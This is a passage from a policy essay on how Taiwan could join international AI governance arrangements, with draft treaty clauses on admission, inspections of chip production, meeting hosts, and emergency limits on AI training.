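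China might apply later, as Forethought hopes. Taiwan was a founding member of the Asian Development Bank but lost its name there when China joined 20 years later. The club could prevent a repeat by requiring newcomers to accept the existing members and their names. Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group would only postpone the dispute, since under Forethought's plan Beijing would still be joining a body open to "Chinese Taipei".

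### An agreement that includes China

An agreement to limit AI would have to include China, which has the second-largest computing capacity. It would also need Taiwan's production records, because a chip register that left out Taiwan's factories would miss most new AI chips. Beijing would have its own reason to want those records, as it did to want nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Without the records, it would have to trust that Taiwan was not supplying a secret American project.

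The Pacific tuna commission is the best model for a joint AI project, because an annex to its treaty allowed Taiwan to join without being voted in or invited, and China has tolerated Taiwan's participation.

An AI treaty might give Taiwan less influence, because Scher and colleagues reserve final decisions for the United States and China. Like Taiwan, Japan and Germany would have no seat on the Executive Council. But the council could invite them to its debates and show them sensitive information because they would be parties to the treaty. It could not invite Taiwan, a non-party, though an annex could allow the council to do the same for Taiwan.

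Taipei would be very unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors in its data centres. Neither Taiwan nor China has agreed to let the other board its boats in the Pacific. An AI agreement could send international staff instead and let each participant refuse individual inspectors, as governments under IAEA inspection can.

If Beijing rejected the annex, the United States could guarantee inspections through a three-party agreement like the one for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. The guarantee would be weaker for chips than it was for nuclear material. In the 1970s Taiwan needed American reactor fuel, and the United States needed little from Taiwan. Today TSMC relies on American equipment and design software, but American AI companies rely just as heavily on TSMC, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would ever cut TSMC off.

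### A body inside the UN system

Taiwan could not join a UN agency for AI that admitted only states. It could not count on observer status either, since UN secretariats usually wait for Beijing's agreement before inviting Taiwan. The most useful arrangement would then be a three-party inspection agreement between the agency, the United States and the authorities in Taiwan. The agency could describe its relations with Taipei as non-governmental, as the IAEA does.

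Such an agreement would supply production records and inspections, but it would not give Taiwan a vote or a way to share secrets with the agency's members. A yearly invitation to the agency's main meeting would add little.

Governments could avoid some of these limits by dividing the work between the UN and a separate commission. The 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks sets general rules, while separate commissions manage the fishing and let Taiwan take part. Similarly, the UN could adopt principles for advanced AI while a separate commission kept the chip register. Many countries with few chips would probably resist, because they have more influence in the UN than they would in a commission of chip producers. Beijing might also insist on a UN body because UN rules keep Taiwan out.

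### A draft admission clause

The clauses below are illustrations based on Taiwan's experience. They do not come from any of the published proposals. The first adapts the WTO's membership test:

> Any state or territory may join if it has full autonomy over the export of advanced AI chips and over the licensing and inspection of large computing facilities.

Taiwan meets the "full autonomy" condition because its own government licenses exports and regulates data centres, and no official in Beijing can overrule it. American rules restrict some sales of chips that TSMC makes with American technology, but they also restrict factories in other countries. "Full autonomy" therefore has to mean legal authority at home rather than freedom from foreign pressure.

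Beijing could reply that a part of China cannot have full autonomy over anything as sensitive as AI. The autonomy test would not protect Taiwan if the members applied it by consensus after China joined. The treaty should therefore name its first participants in an annex, so that each one qualifies by signing.

**Hong Kong** is a doubtful case. It is a separate customs territory with its own export licences, so it would probably pass the first half of the test. But Beijing is responsible for Hong Kong's defence and imposed a national security law on it in 2020. Beijing could also take over regulating large AI facilities there on national security grounds. In 2020 the United States stopped treating Hong Kong separately from mainland China for export licences.

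A stricter test would exclude Hong Kong, but it might also make the clause unacceptable to Beijing, which relies on Hong Kong's seats in APEC and the WTO to defend its interpretation of Taiwan's seats there. A looser test would give China a second seat and might open a route for smuggled chips. The drafters could admit Hong Kong but count any chip sent there as sent to China, so that admitting it would not affect the export controls.

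**The European Union** fails, although few governments would want to exclude it. It is neither a state nor a territory, and it shares the relevant powers with its members. The EU has a common list of controlled exports, for example, but national governments issue the licences. The clause needs a second sentence for organisations of this kind:

An organisation may also join, within the authority its member states have given it, but it and those states may not both vote on the same matter.

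The wording "state or territory" also doesn't fit the EU, which is neither, and it divides members into two groups, with Taiwan understood to be a territory. A single word for all members, such as "jurisdiction", would cover Taiwan, Japan and the EU without sorting them. A final sentence could add that joining implies nothing about any participant's political status, as the Pacific tuna treaty provides.

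### Entry, status and meetings

An admission test does not prevent the disputes that have troubled Taiwan elsewhere. Three more clauses could make them less likely. The first concerns entry:

> The participants named in the annex join on the same day. If one has not accepted within a year, the others may go ahead without it, and it may join later on the terms already agreed.

The clause is modeled on APEC's simultaneous admission of China and Taiwan, but it would put less pressure on Beijing in an AI agreement. APEC could carry on without China, whereas a treaty to limit AI would achieve little without it. Beijing would know that the threat to go ahead was weak, and could demand poor terms for Taiwan in return for signing. The threat would be credible from a group of countries that was ready to build AI without China. For a treaty that includes China, the United States would do better to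 make its own signature conditional on acceptable terms for Taiwan.

The second clause replaces yearly invitations:

> A participant keeps its status until it withdraws with a year's notice. Nobody may change its name, rights or status without its consent. The other participants may suspend it only if an independent panel finds a serious breach.

The World Health Organization dropped Taiwan in 2017 just by not sending it an invitation. A joint AI project could instead require a government that wanted Taiwan out to prove that Taiwan had broken the rules. A seat that could never be revoked would go too far, because a participant could break the limits on AI and still block any response. Independent experts would be safer judges of a breach than the other members, who might have to choose between following the evidence and protecting their trade with China.

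The third clause deals with hosts:

> A host admits every participant's delegates under the names in the annex, and confirms this in writing 60 days before a meeting. If it does not, the meeting moves to the organisation's headquarters. A participant that a host has kept out may ask within 30 days for a review of any decision.

Cameroon issued the disputed registration papers only about five weeks before the WTO conference in Yaoundé, which left little time for a solution. An earlier deadline and a ready alternative would give the secretariat an option besides mediation. The annex should give each name in every official language, because "Chinese Taipei" has two competing Chinese translations.

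The right of review adapts the Pacific tuna commission's rule for members that missed a decision. China kept Taiwan's economics minister out of an APEC meeting in 2026, so it might reject this clause if it expected to host meetings. The members could then agree to meet only at the headquarters, in a country that accepted the names in advance.

### Beijing's likely reaction

Beijing would almost certainly protest any seat for Taiwan. It protested even when Taiwan was only a guest at Pax Silica, so giving Taiwan a low rank would not avoid a protest. But Beijing has stayed in APEC, the WTO and the Pacific tuna commission with Taiwan as a full participant. Beijing's own working rules allow case-by-case arrangements in bodies that admit regions as well as states.

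The objection is stronger against a club that builds AI with military uses. Beijing could respond with military drills or trade restrictions, and Taiwan would suffer most. But Beijing's main complaint would probably be that its rivals were building such a system with chips it could not buy. Forethought suggests that some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States pursued AGI alone. Taiwan's factories would be exposed to such threats whether or not its government was a member. Since Taiwan would bear much of the risk either way, its government should at least be able to decide whether joining was worth it.

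### Contracts with chip companies

A project could also try to contract directly with TSMC, without involving Taiwan's government. This is a good option for a project that only needs chips. AI companies already get their chips this way, and Forethought's plan would let very large companies buy non-voting shares. A register of advanced chips could likewise begin with reports from a few companies.

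Contracts would not be enough for a project that had to check those reports, because searches and penalties would still need the Taiwanese government. The government also influences what TSMC can offer. In July 2026, after TSMC announced a further US$100 billion of investment in the United States, Taiwan's cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). TSMC might therefore be unable to promise a project the newest production lines on the project's own territory, even if the company's managers were willing.

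### Duties without a vote

The remaining objection is that a lesser status would make Taiwan obey rules that others write. The plan by Scher and colleagues has this weakness. The head of its technical body could lower the limits on AI training immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last 30 days, and the United States and China could then extend it. If Taiwan had declared itself bound, it would have to comply despite not being a party to the treaty.

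Most other governments would also have no vote on the limits, but they would have chosen to become parties. Taiwan would not have made that choice, so it could reasonably ask for something in exchange. It has more to bargain with than it had in the nuclear talks, because no register of AI chips would work without its factories.

A general right to reject new rules would be hard to grant, since dangerous advances in AI might require a response within days. Taiwan could instead accept emergency limits for 30 days and get a vote on any extension. If Beijing refused to let Taiwan vote, an independent panel could review whether the extended limits treated Taiwan unfairly, and either side could take a dispute to binding arbitration. Taiwan and China have both accepted these procedures for tuna fishing.
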